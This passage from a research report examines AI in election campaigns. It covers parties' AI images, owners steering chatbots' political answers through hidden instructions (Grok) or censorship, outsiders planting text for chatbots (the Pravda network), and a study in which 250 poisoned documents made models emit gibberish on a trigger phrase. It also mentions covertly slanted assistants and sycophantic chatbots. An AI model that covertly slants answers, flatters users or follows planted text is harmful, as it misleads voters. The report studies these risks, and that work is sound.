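| Netherlands, 2025 | HEIO | 3,448 political accounts on four platforms, six weeks | 845 of over 65,000 | Highest rates among small parties, far-right parties and parody accounts |
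| Dutch municipalities, 2026 | University of Amsterdam | 30 municipalities on four platforms, first ten days | 192 | PVV the most |

AI images were rare overall. In Kruschinski and Votta's count, the AfD published about a tenth of all posts but more than half of those with AI images. It used them in 7.0% of its posts, while the other major parties together used them in 0.4% of theirs.

The two German teams found AI images in different ways. Geise and colleagues relied on trained coders, who looked for signs such as faulty textures and hands with six fingers. The researchers then ran the suspected images through two detection programs, but set both programs aside because their results differed so much. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means almost certainly AI-made, one program gave a median score of 0.77 and the other, Sightengine, gave 0.02.

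Kruschinski and Votta used Sightengine to screen every image, and coders checked those that scored at least 0.1. In their own test, this screening missed about 18% of AI images. If Geise and colleagues' coders were right about the images they flagged as AI, the screening would have missed at least half of those images.

Coders who expect the AfD to use AI may examine its posts more closely. Sightengine analyses pixels regardless of party, but it may miss AI images under slogans and logos. The two methods have different weaknesses but gave similar results. The AfD accounted for 57% of the AI images in Geise and colleagues' count and 53% of the AI posts in Kruschinski and Votta's. Missed images could explain the whole gap in the larger count only if the screening missed about 94% of the other major parties' AI posts and none of the AfD's.

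The French count is weaker evidence. Reconquête, the party of Éric Zemmour, had 11 AI posts on each of three platforms, and the 51 posts in the count contained only 25 different images. Romano and colleagues did not report how many posts each party published, so their count cannot show what share of each party's posts used AI. They also kept only images that both investigators and software judged to be AI-made, which probably favours obvious fakes, because a dramatic scene of a country in ruins is easier to recognise as AI than a retouched portrait.

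Left-wing populists do not fit the pattern of heavy AI use. Romano and colleagues found no AI images from France Unbowed, France's main left-wing populist party. In Germany, the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, which combines left-wing economics with nationalism and which many political scientists call populist, published one AI post among 692 in Kruschinski and Votta's data. Two parties are limited evidence, but they suggest that heavy use is linked more to the radical right than to populism in general. Immigration was the most common topic of the German AI posts, at 34%.

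### Do small budgets or biased searches explain the difference?

Some researchers expect AI to appeal to any party with little money. Minor parties in Germany used AI images in 9.2% of their posts, more than the AfD did. But three of the 29 minor parties published 164 of the 181 AI posts, and 22 published none. The three were the Party of Progress, the neo-Nazi party The Homeland and the regionalist Bavaria Party, which have little in common politically. Cheap tools evidently let a party with little money use AI heavily, but most such parties did not.

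The AfD is a large party with seats in parliament and ample resources, so a lack of money does not explain its use of AI either. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) finds that American incumbents use AI less than their opponents, but Hungary's populist Fidesz party used it intensively as the incumbent, after 16 years in power.

Researchers may also find more AI among populists because they look there. ISD collected 883 posts from the German far right, including 102 AI-made music videos, but a study of one camp cannot show that that camp uses AI more than others do. Romano and colleagues began their survey of all French parties after an earlier investigation had found AI images in National Rally's campaign. This objection applies less to Kruschinski and Votta, who screened every party's posts with the same automated method.

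### Centrists, the left and American Republicans

Politicians whom few would call populist use AI too. Andrew Cuomo, a centrist Democrat who ran for mayor of New York as an independent in 2025, released an advertisement that used AI to show him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. His campaign also posted and quickly deleted an AI video that portrayed supporters of his left-wing rival Zohran Mamdani as criminals. Jasmine Crockett, who lost the Democratic Senate primary in Texas, also used AI in her advertising.

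In Germany, the Social Democrats' youth wing used an AI image to promise punctual public transport everywhere. In Hungary, a website close to the left-wing Democratic Coalition used AI videos to campaign against voting rights for Hungarians living abroad. *Fearmongering with AI-generated videos, manipulated speeches and Péter Magyar's Trump moment*, from EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, describes the videos, in which AI-generated people talk about how they will use their votes. The campaign presented a group of outsiders as a threat, as radical-right parties often do, although a left-wing party stood to benefit.

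About four fifths of the AI advertisements that the Wesleyan Media Project found in the US midterms came from Republican or conservative sponsors. If each side produced the same number of advertisements, Republican ones were about four times as likely to use AI. But this does not show that populists use AI more, because Republicans include both populists and conventional conservatives. The fake Talarico, for example, came from a committee of the party establishment. To test whether populists use AI more, researchers would have to classify candidates by how often they set the people against an elite, then compare AI use within each party.

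Canadian evidence also doesn't measure populist campaigns directly. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a deepfake detector on images from X, Bluesky and Reddit. It flagged 9.2% of the images shared by right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those shared by left-leaning accounts. These accounts belonged to social media users rather than parties, and right-leaning users may not be populist.

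### Are the images more deceptive?

The German counts measure deception only indirectly, through missing labels. In Kruschinski and Votta's data, the AfD labelled 4.0% of its AI posts, compared with 36.7% for the other major parties. Several established parties had agreed before the election to label AI content. But minor parties labelled only 4.4% of their AI posts, so a missing label does not distinguish populists from other parties outside the mainstream. Geise and colleagues found no labels, even on images from mainstream parties.

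An unlabelled AI image also does not always mislead people about something that matters. For example, a local branch of the Social Democrats used a realistic AI picture of citizens to promise stable pensions. A viewer might wrongly think these people exist, but parties have long hired models for such pictures.

A realistic picture of a crime that never happened is more troubling because viewers may take it as evidence. About 81% of the AfD's AI posts looked realistic, compared with 70% across all parties. The AfD showed people as criminals or illegal immigrants in 6.8% of its AI posts (roughly 34 posts), while the other major parties did so in 0.4% (roughly one post). These results show that the AfD's images had more potential to deceive, but they don't measure how often the images did so, because neither German team checked whether the posts made false claims.

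Sometimes AI only makes an older kind of deception more vivid. In October 2025 the youth wing of Fidesz accused a politician from Tisza, the main opposition party, of wanting to bring back compulsory military service. The accusation relied on a misleadingly edited video clip, according to EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026). The youth wing also spread AI videos of what would supposedly happen if Tisza won. It could have made the false accusation without AI.

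### The PVV's Facebook page

The most successful AI campaign that HEIO found was a Facebook page called "We will not press charges against Geert Wilders". The magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* had revealed in December 2024 that two PVV members of parliament created and shared AI images there. The images attacked migrants, minorities and opponents such as Frans Timmermans, the leader of the joint Green and Labour list. The page sometimes published dozens of new images a day, so its administrators could see which themes drew the strongest response and make more images about them.

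HEIO had 74 million views between June and October 2025, and more engagement than any other political Facebook page in the country. During the campaign, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* found dozens of death threats against Timmermans under its posts. His party filed a criminal complaint, and the page disappeared. DutchNews (2025) reported that Wilders called the MPs' actions "inappropriate and scandalous" but announced no measures against them.

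On 29 October the PVV came a close second to the centrist party D66, with each winning about 17% of the vote, according to International IDEA. The PVV won 26 of the 150 seats, down from 37 in 2023. Polls in August 2025 had pointed to about 27 (DutchNews, 2025). The page therefore produced no visible surge, although the PVV might have done worse without it. The page may also have hurt Timmermans more than it helped Wilders. Timmermans's list lost seats too, and he resigned as leader.

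### Fidesz and the Hungarian election of 2026

Fidesz had more money than its rivals and a practical reason to try AI. Before Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in 2025, Fidesz and its allies had spent €9.2 million on the two companies' platforms, 87% of all such spending in Hungary. Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025) suggests that the loss of this advertising pushed the party towards AI videos. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026) found that Meta's filter for political advertising often failed to catch these videos, so they could replace some of the lost advertisements.

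Fidesz told voters that Tisza would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. In February 2026 Reuters described a 33-second video from Fidesz's Budapest branch in which a little girl weeps at a window while soldiers execute her father, who kneels blindfolded in a Hungarian uniform. The video showed voters something that had not happened and that Tisza said it would prevent.

Demény and colleagues judged Fidesz and its allies to be the heaviest users of AI video in the campaign, and the Democratic Coalition to be the only significant user in the opposition. In their survey, 73% of respondents had seen AI-made or manipulated political videos on social media. Of these, 52% had at some point been unsure whether a video was real, and 37% had believed one that turned out to be fake, a figure that excludes anyone who never discovered the mistake.

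Fidesz lost heavily, winning 36.3% of the domestic party-list vote and 52 of 199 seats, while Tisza won 55.8% and 141 seats. *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, an analysis by the Hungarian think tank Political Capital, argues that the AI campaign had reached saturation and mainly reinforced the views of existing government supporters. Surveys fit this account. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. Among government supporters, 78% believed the claim that Ukraine and the West wanted to draw Hungary into the war, but 62% of the wider public rejected it.

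However, the surveys cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the war message, which Fidesz spread by many other means. Voters were also angry about corruption and living standards, and for the first time in years they had a credible alternative. Fidesz's defeat shows only that heavy use of AI, even with the resources of government, was not enough to win. The AfD doubled its share of the vote to 20.8% in 2025, but that result does not show that AI helped it.

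### Do populists gain more attention or support?

Kruschinski and Votta found that AI posts drew about 34% more likes, comments and shares than other posts. They detected no difference in this advantage between major and minor parties, but it could plausibly have been anywhere from 38% smaller to 65% larger for minor parties than for major ones. They did not test whether AI helped the AfD more than its rivals. Because the AfD published most of the AI posts, the average may be a poor guide to other parties' results.

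Far-right parties drew about seven times as much engagement as centre-left parties, after adjusting for AI use and several other factors, so the same percentage increase would bring them more additional engagement. If AI raised engagement by 34% for everyone, a post that normally drew 100 reactions would gain 34, while one that normally drew 700 would gain 238. But AI may not have caused the increase, since parties may use it for topics that would have attracted attention anyway.

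A single account can distort such comparisons, as Dutch figures show. On Facebook, the median AI post drew about 23 times as much engagement as the median post without AI, but the PVV's advantage came from the very popular Wilders page. On TikTok, posts without AI did better, and on Instagram and X there was no significant difference. Format may matter more than AI. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024), a study of 239,526 Instagram images from the US presidential election, found that being a meme predicted engagement better than being AI-made, although images that were both did especially well.

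Counts of party posts leave out the AI content that supporters make. A Dutch AI-generated song against asylum centres reached number two on Spotify's national chart in 2025, with more than a million streams in 13 days. HEIO identified its maker and found no extremist ties. The song may have helped anti-immigration parties without any party paying for it.

To learn whether populist voters respond differently to synthetic media, researchers could show supporters of populist and other parties the same message about crime. Half of each group would see it with an AI-made picture and half without, and the researchers would compare the picture's effect in the two groups. This takes many participants. Suppose 400 of 2,000 participants support a populist party, and answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is

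√(25² × (4/400 + 4/1,600)) ≈ 2.8 points.

The experiment could then reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. A conversation with a chatbot typically moves policy opinions by about 10 points, and a single picture probably does much less, so finding no difference in a study of this size would be weak evidence that none exists. The researchers should also show some participants a real photograph of a similar scene. If populist voters reacted just as strongly to the photograph, their concern about crime would explain the reaction, and AI would matter only because it makes such pictures easier to produce.

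## Whether the owner of a chatbot can steer its users' opinions

A chatbot's owner could gain an opinion monopoly only if many people relied on the chatbot for political information, the owner controlled its answers, those answers changed minds, and rivals did not correct its slant. Owners can change a chatbot's political answers, and slanted AI tools have shifted opinions in experiments. But few people depend on chatbots for political information so far. Researchers also invented the slants they tested, so the experiments do not show what any real owner has achieved.

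### How many people ask chatbots about politics

The broadest figures come from an annual survey by the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. The trade publication Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in the UK or the US.

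Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Intensive consumers will probably read about the same events elsewhere, so a slanted answer is less likely to be the only account they see. Young people are more exposed to slanted answers than older people, since 17% of the youngest group use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest.

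An owner could also try to weaken those other sources. A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable, so a chatbot could advise them to distrust the newspapers most likely to expose it. Many would not check, since fewer than half of the people who used chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through to the original source (4% of all respondents in 27 markets, compared with the 9% who used chatbots for news).

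Voting advice is a smaller use. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the University of Amsterdam (2025) reported that 77% of more than 1,000 people surveyed said they were unlikely to ask AI for voting advice, and 13% were undecided. Among those aged 55 and older, 5.9% were likely to ask, according to the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. People may ask more often than they expect to, especially in a short campaign.

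Providers' shares are harder to establish because many people use several chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries, 22% of respondents used ChatGPT every week and 11% used Google's Gemini. Google also reaches people who never open a chatbot. In the same survey, 54% had seen an AI-written answer in a search engine in the past week. Google omits such answers from some searches about breaking news but shows them for background questions about the same events.

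### Four ways to change an answer

An LLM's political answers depend first on its training data. If most of the text about a strike comes from employers, the model will probably describe the strike much as employers do. An owner can choose the texts, but can hardly predict how billions of pages will affect one answer. Post-training gives the owner more direct control. The owner can reward the model for answers that present both sides, for example, or that criticise trade unions.

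The owner can also add hidden instructions without retraining the model, as xAI did with Grok. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), the company that offers a chatbot need not be the one that trained the model. A newspaper or a political party can rent a model and write its own instructions.

The fourth way is to change how search results are ranked. Many chatbots look for web pages that match the user's question, add them to the prompt and base the answer on them. If the owner ranks party websites above newspapers, the same model will give different answers.

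A short instruction can make a chatbot take political positions it would otherwise refuse to take. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, made liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 by adding a few words to each message. The ordinary version refused to take a position on 76% of the statements in a political questionnaire, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal version.

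But instructions do not give an owner complete control. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) instructed a writing assistant to always argue for one side, but it drifted towards the user's opinion when the user argued strongly for the other side. To counter this, they repeated the instruction just before the last sentence the user had written. Even then, only 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

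### What xAI changed in Grok

Grok is the best-documented case of an owner changing a chatbot's political answers. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said an employee had added it without asking for approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and the company began publishing them.

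The change that preceded Grok's antisemitic posts came in July. That month, users also noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its view on Israel and the Palestinians. Musk's posts could therefore influence its answers even if nobody had told the model to agree with him.

The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok in 2025. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. xAI had changed the answers within days, but not consistently in one direction.

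These cases came to light partly because xAI's changes were clumsy and partly because Grok answers in public on X, where thousands of people can compare its replies. An owner who trained a model to leave out a few inconvenient facts would be much harder to catch, and publishing the model's instructions would not reveal the omission. The known cases show that an owner can change political answers quickly, but they are a poor guide to how often owners do it.

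### Political refusals in Chinese models

Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular abroad in January 2025, and users soon found that it would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Sometimes it began an answer and then replaced it with a refusal, which suggests a separate filter was checking the text.

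In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and gave shorter, less accurate answers when they did reply. An answer that sounds complete but omits facts such as arrests is more likely to mislead users than a refusal, because they can see a refusal and look elsewhere.

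DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so other companies can train them further. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. A skilled competitor can undo some political censorship this way, but that doesn't change the answers people get in DeepSeek's own app.

### Planting text for chatbots to find

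Outsiders can also try to influence a chatbot by publishing text that it will learn from or find in a search. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network is the usual example. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a much less alarming result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had covered little, so a lack of better sources may explain them.

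The two rates differ partly because the questions differed. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help promoting it. Its audit shows how chatbots can fail when prompted this way, but not how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda. The lower rate is probably closer to ordinary use, although researchers selected those questions too.

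Changing a model through its training data may take fewer documents than people once thought. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. This is a much simpler effect than a lasting change in how a model describes a war that thousands of other documents also cover.

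A party may be able to influence chatbots just by letting AI companies read what it publishes. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) examines chatbots' voting advice in Japan's 2026 election. Major Japanese news outlets block the software that AI companies use to read websites, but the Japanese Communist Party keeps its site and its newspaper open. In 42% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, party websites, mainly the Communists', were the most common type of source. The models also often treated the party's newspaper as independent journalism. Newspapers that block AI companies to protect their income may therefore increase the influence of parties that leave their text open.

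### Experiments with slanted assistants

Most experiments on AI persuasion use a chatbot that argues for a position. An owner who wanted to avoid attention would more likely slant a tool that people use for something else. Jakesch and colleagues tested this early on with a writing assistant, asking 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, while two others received suggestions from GPT-3 that completed their sentences as they typed and favored one side.

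People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good for society, and an assistant critical of social media had an equally large effect in the opposite direction. Laziness explains only part of this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post were still affected.

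Participants' opinions changed less than their writing did. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants shifted opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which would be about 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points.

Most participants did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. People may therefore be least likely to notice a slant that confirms what they already think. Opinions on the topic were easy to influence, however, because Jakesch and colleagues had avoided issues on which people hold entrenched views.

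Some of the same researchers later ran two experiments on more political topics, with 2,582 participants (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, suggestions in favour of standardised tests in schools moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or roughly 12 points out of 100. A list of the same arguments had a smaller effect. Opinions shifted even among the 30% or so of participants who accepted no suggestions.

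In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks before people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Neither experiment showed whether the change lasted.

Fisher and colleagues had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, chat with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without knowing which. In one task, participants asked about two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they acted as mayor and divided money among schools, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

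The chatbots influenced people from the opposite party as well. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The chatbots used much the same rhetorical techniques whatever their slant but stressed different subjects. The conservative one talked about safety, for example, while the liberal one talked more about fairness.

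Such shifts are less likely when people already care about the question. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots argued for higher or lower US defence spending. Moderates tended to move towards the chatbot's position, but people with strong views often resisted or became more certain of their own. An owner may therefore find it easier to shape opinion on a new or neglected issue than to change the minds of committed partisans.

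All these effects are larger than the 2 points assumed in the earlier calculation of what one company could achieve. But the participants used a strongly slanted tool and answered questions about the same subject soon after. An owner who wanted to stay unnoticed would have to use a weaker slant, and users would also read and hear other things.

### Whether warnings help

Critics who expose a chatbot's slant may not protect its users from it. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, but it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who missed it. This comparison is weak because the groups were small and the researchers did not randomly assign who would notice the slant. People who said they knew more about AI than others did were sometimes less affected.

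The second autocomplete experiment is a better test, because the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found a warning that did help people resist persuasion. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT, which tried to change their minds. Before the discussion, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

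Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. The warning may have reduced ChatGPT's influence by more than 28%, because the researchers selected people who agreed with the mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time without any conversation. If that explains 0.2 points of the fall in each group, ChatGPT accounted for 1.0 point in the unwarned group, and the warning removed about a third of that.

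The two kinds of warning appealed to different motives. Some people were warned only that a tool was biased. Others were warned that it was biased against their own side, and they responded by writing more and arguing back. It is also easier to argue with a chatbot than with a grey suggestion in the middle of one's own sentence. But ChatGPT was arguing for the view of most economists, so the warning helped people hold on to mistaken views, and a politician could use the same attack to discredit a chatbot that was accurate.

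### Whether rival chatbots lean the same way

Competing chatbots limit an owner's power to steer opinion if their slants differ. In the United States, most models seem to lean somewhat to the left. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models, and both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in most of them. These are perceptions, and a reader may see a slant in an accurate answer, but the results make it unlikely that the slants of the main American models cancel out.

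The pattern is different in tests of chatbots' voting advice. Researchers usually invent voters whose views match a party's, then ask the chatbot which party each voter should support.

| Election | Systems tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2025 | Four chatbots | The same two parties came first in over 56% of cases |
| Japan, 2026 | Five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | Voters with left-wing views were sent to the Communist Party |
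| Hungary, 2026 | ChatGPT and Gemini | ChatGPT rarely recommended Tisza to voters who matched it |
| Denmark, 2026 | Several popular chatbots | All were at the centre or left of it, and favoured certain parties |

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested the chatbots by comparing them with two established voting aids in *AP warns: chatbots give biased voting advice* (2025). According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the chatbots ranked Geert Wilders's PVV first in 30% of cases and the joint Green and Labour list first in 25%. One chatbot chose one of these two in more than 80% of cases. Some parties almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched theirs exactly.

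The chatbots seem to have sorted voters into two camps and named the best-known party in each, which is not a slant to the left or the right. Parties in the middle would lose out, and users would not get better advice by switching to another chatbot with the same habit. The centrist D66, which the chatbots seldom put first, narrowly won the election. The advice may have had some effect, but it clearly did not decide the result.

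In Japan, Miyazaki and Hall collected 36,300 answers from models advising invented voters. Telling a model that the voter opposed amending the constitution made it 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Communists, even though two other parties held equally left-wing views on that issue. Sex, region and other personal details changed the advice by 7 points at most. The models came from three competing companies, so one owner's politics cannot explain why they agreed. The party's open website is a plausible explanation, and removing the site from the search results would be a good way to test this.

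One of the two versions of Grok searched only the web, while the other also searched X, which many Americans regard as a right-wing network. Surprisingly, searching X moved the advice slightly to the left, and the left-wing party Reiwa gained 1.9 points. An owner's platform can therefore affect a chatbot differently in each country.

For the Hungarian test, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), the civil liberties group Liberties used five sets of beliefs, one for each party. The news site GMX reported that ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza to a voter whose beliefs matched the party's in 90% of cases. Tisza then won with more than half of the vote. In Denmark, the University of Copenhagen (2026) tested models with a voting aid from the 2022 election, which may put newer party positions at a disadvantage.

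Some of the bad advice chatbots give also comes from errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The company also gives a failure rate of 90%, but that figure combines errors with bias and poor choice of sources, so it is weak evidence of political slant.

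Users may also choose chatbots that share their politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could check facts with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot, and 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. If real users do the same, the owner of an openly partisan chatbot will mostly reach people who already agree. That would make an opinion monopoly less likely, but it may leave each side more convinced that it is right.

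Chatbots that flatter their users would have a similar result, because a chatbot that agrees with everybody cannot move everybody in one direction. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), sycophantic chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more often than other people do, and users prefer them. An owner who wants both popularity and influence therefore has to decide how often the chatbot should contradict its users. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment with 83 people, in which a chatbot that opposed participants' arguments changed their opinions more than one that supported their arguments.

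### Why questionnaires may not match real use

Many audits measure a model's politics with a questionnaire. A researcher might give a chatbot the 38 statements of a German voting aid and ask it to agree, disagree or stay neutral. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but voters seldom question chatbots this way. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, participants used 81% of their first questions about a topic to ask what it was. Only about 6% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, although 48% did so when they had to divide a budget.

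The way a question is asked can also determine the answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models gave different answers when they could reply freely instead of choosing an option, and when the wording changed slightly. A model that picks "agree" in a test may give a balanced summary when a student asks about the same policy.

The error can also go in the other direction, because a neutral score does not guarantee that a chatbot will leave its users' opinions unchanged. The neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment refused to answer most of the questionnaire, yet people who asked it about two causes that liberals usually support became more favourable to them, whatever their party. Learning what the policies were may have been enough to change their minds, since the experiment had no comparison group that studied the topics without a chatbot.

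In the Japanese results, the models' recommendations depended heavily on what the user revealed. When the models knew nothing about a voter's views, three of the five most often recommended the governing conservatives, and Gemini refused to choose in 66% of cases. Once the voter expressed left-wing views, the same models switched to recommending the Communists. An auditor who used only one kind of question would have classified these models as either conservative or far left, depending on the question.

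A more realistic method is to let people talk with an ordinary chatbot and measure how their opinions change. *DeliberationBench* (2026) does this with almost no added instructions, while a control group talks about travel. Because a change of opinion can be a sign of learning, the study compares the changes with those in deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss policies at length. If a chatbot moves people in a direction that informed discussion does not, there is more reason to question its owner about the cause.

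### When AI narrows debate and when it widens it

Even without a political slant, AI could make public debate more uniform if many people and newspapers relied on the same few models. Two simulations suggest that the effect depends on how varied the content is to begin with. In *Autonomous AI imitators increase diversity in homogeneous information ecosystems*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) took all 104,761 articles that Danish news organisations published online in 2022 and replaced up to half of them with GPT-4o's imitations of other outlets' reports on the same event.

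Many Danish articles relied on the national news agency and were already much alike, and the AI versions made the coverage more varied. When the researchers removed the articles based on agency reports, the remaining collection was more diverse. In that collection, AI articles that imitated a single source made coverage more uniform, while those that combined two sources made it more varied.

The measure of variety was how closely the texts resembled each other, not how many points of view they contained. Two articles can use different words to give the same account of a strike. The AI articles were also shorter than the human ones and named fewer people and organisations, so readers could get more variety of style but less information.

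Li, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics*, simulated people who adjust their opinions in response to their neighbours' opinions, an LLM's output or both. Opinions were 38.6% more diverse when everyone relied partly on the LLM than when nobody used it. When everyone relied on it completely, they all ended up with the opinion in its output.

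The second result follows from the model's assumptions, because people who listen to only one source will repeat it. The first is more interesting because an LLM can add an opinion that a group would not otherwise hear, as long as its members keep talking to each other. Adding sources with opposite, neutral or random opinions also reduced the influence of a biased LLM. But real users may not behave like simulated ones, and neither study measured whether AI has changed the range of opinion in any country.

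### Whether anyone holds an opinion monopoly

No chatbot owner appears to hold an opinion monopoly today. The strongest evidence is for owners' control over a chatbot's answers, which xAI and Chinese developers have demonstrated in public. Experiments also establish that a hidden slant can change opinions immediately, at least on subjects on which people are undecided. It is an inference that these changes last and that they happen to ordinary users of a real product. The case for such a monopoly is weakest on reach, because so few people treat AI as their main source of news.

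The Chinese government comes closest to controlling public opinion. It censors newspapers and television, blocks many foreign websites, and can require every domestic chatbot to avoid the same subjects. Chatbots extend its control to questions that people ask in private, but its control does not come from them.

The Japanese case may be a better warning for democracies than Grok. Rival companies' models gave the same questionable advice though no owner had ordered it, and a user who compared several could have taken their agreement as confirmation.

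Researchers could survey the same users of Grok and of other chatbots every month. When xAI next changes Grok's political answers, they could check whether the opinions of Grok's users diverge from those of the other chatbots' users. A clear shift on the affected subjects, and on no others, would be the first good evidence that an owner had steered users' opinions through a chatbot.

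## Whether disclosure rules and other laws limit the misuse

A law that makes campaigns label their fake videos does nothing about a chatbot owner who leaves out inconvenient facts. Lawmakers have used different remedies for different harms:

| Harm | Usual remedy | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Voters mistake a fake for a real recording | Labels, or bans on deceptive deepfakes | US state laws, the EU's AI Act |
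| An AI system covertly distorts people's judgement | A ban on manipulative techniques | The AI Act |
| Campaigns use personal data to target voters | Advertising rules | The EU's Regulation 2024/900 |
| One owner gains too much opinion power | Media-concentration law | The European Media Freedom Act, German broadcasting law |

### Labels and bans in American states

No federal law requires American campaigns to disclose that an advertisement uses AI. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule on the subject and pointed to an existing ban on fraudulently posing as a spokesperson for an opponent. That ban is hard to apply when the sponsor of a fake is open about making it, as the National Republican Senatorial Committee was with its Talarico video.

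Phone calls are an exception. In January 2024, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission then confirmed that its limits on automated calls cover AI voices and fined the consultant responsible $6 million.

States have filled part of the gap. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* counted 28 states with laws on political deepfakes in January 2026. By 21 October, Public Citizen's *Tracker* listed 33 states that had enacted one, but Massachusetts had let its law lapse and a court had struck down Hawaii's, so 31 states still had one in force.

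Most of these laws require a label instead of banning the content. California, for example, requires political committees to state when an advertisement was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, Minnesota bans unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, even labelled ones, if the distributor intends to hurt the candidate or influence the election. Penalties vary widely. A violation can cost $1,000 in New Mexico and bring up to five years in prison in Mississippi.

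Many of the laws apply only shortly before an election. Texas bans deceptive election deepfakes in the last 30 days, but the Republican committee released its Talarico video in March, nearly eight months before the vote. A short window restricts less speech and covers the days when a victim has the least time to reply, but it also lets campaigns spread fakes in the months before it.

### Why courts have struck down some of these laws

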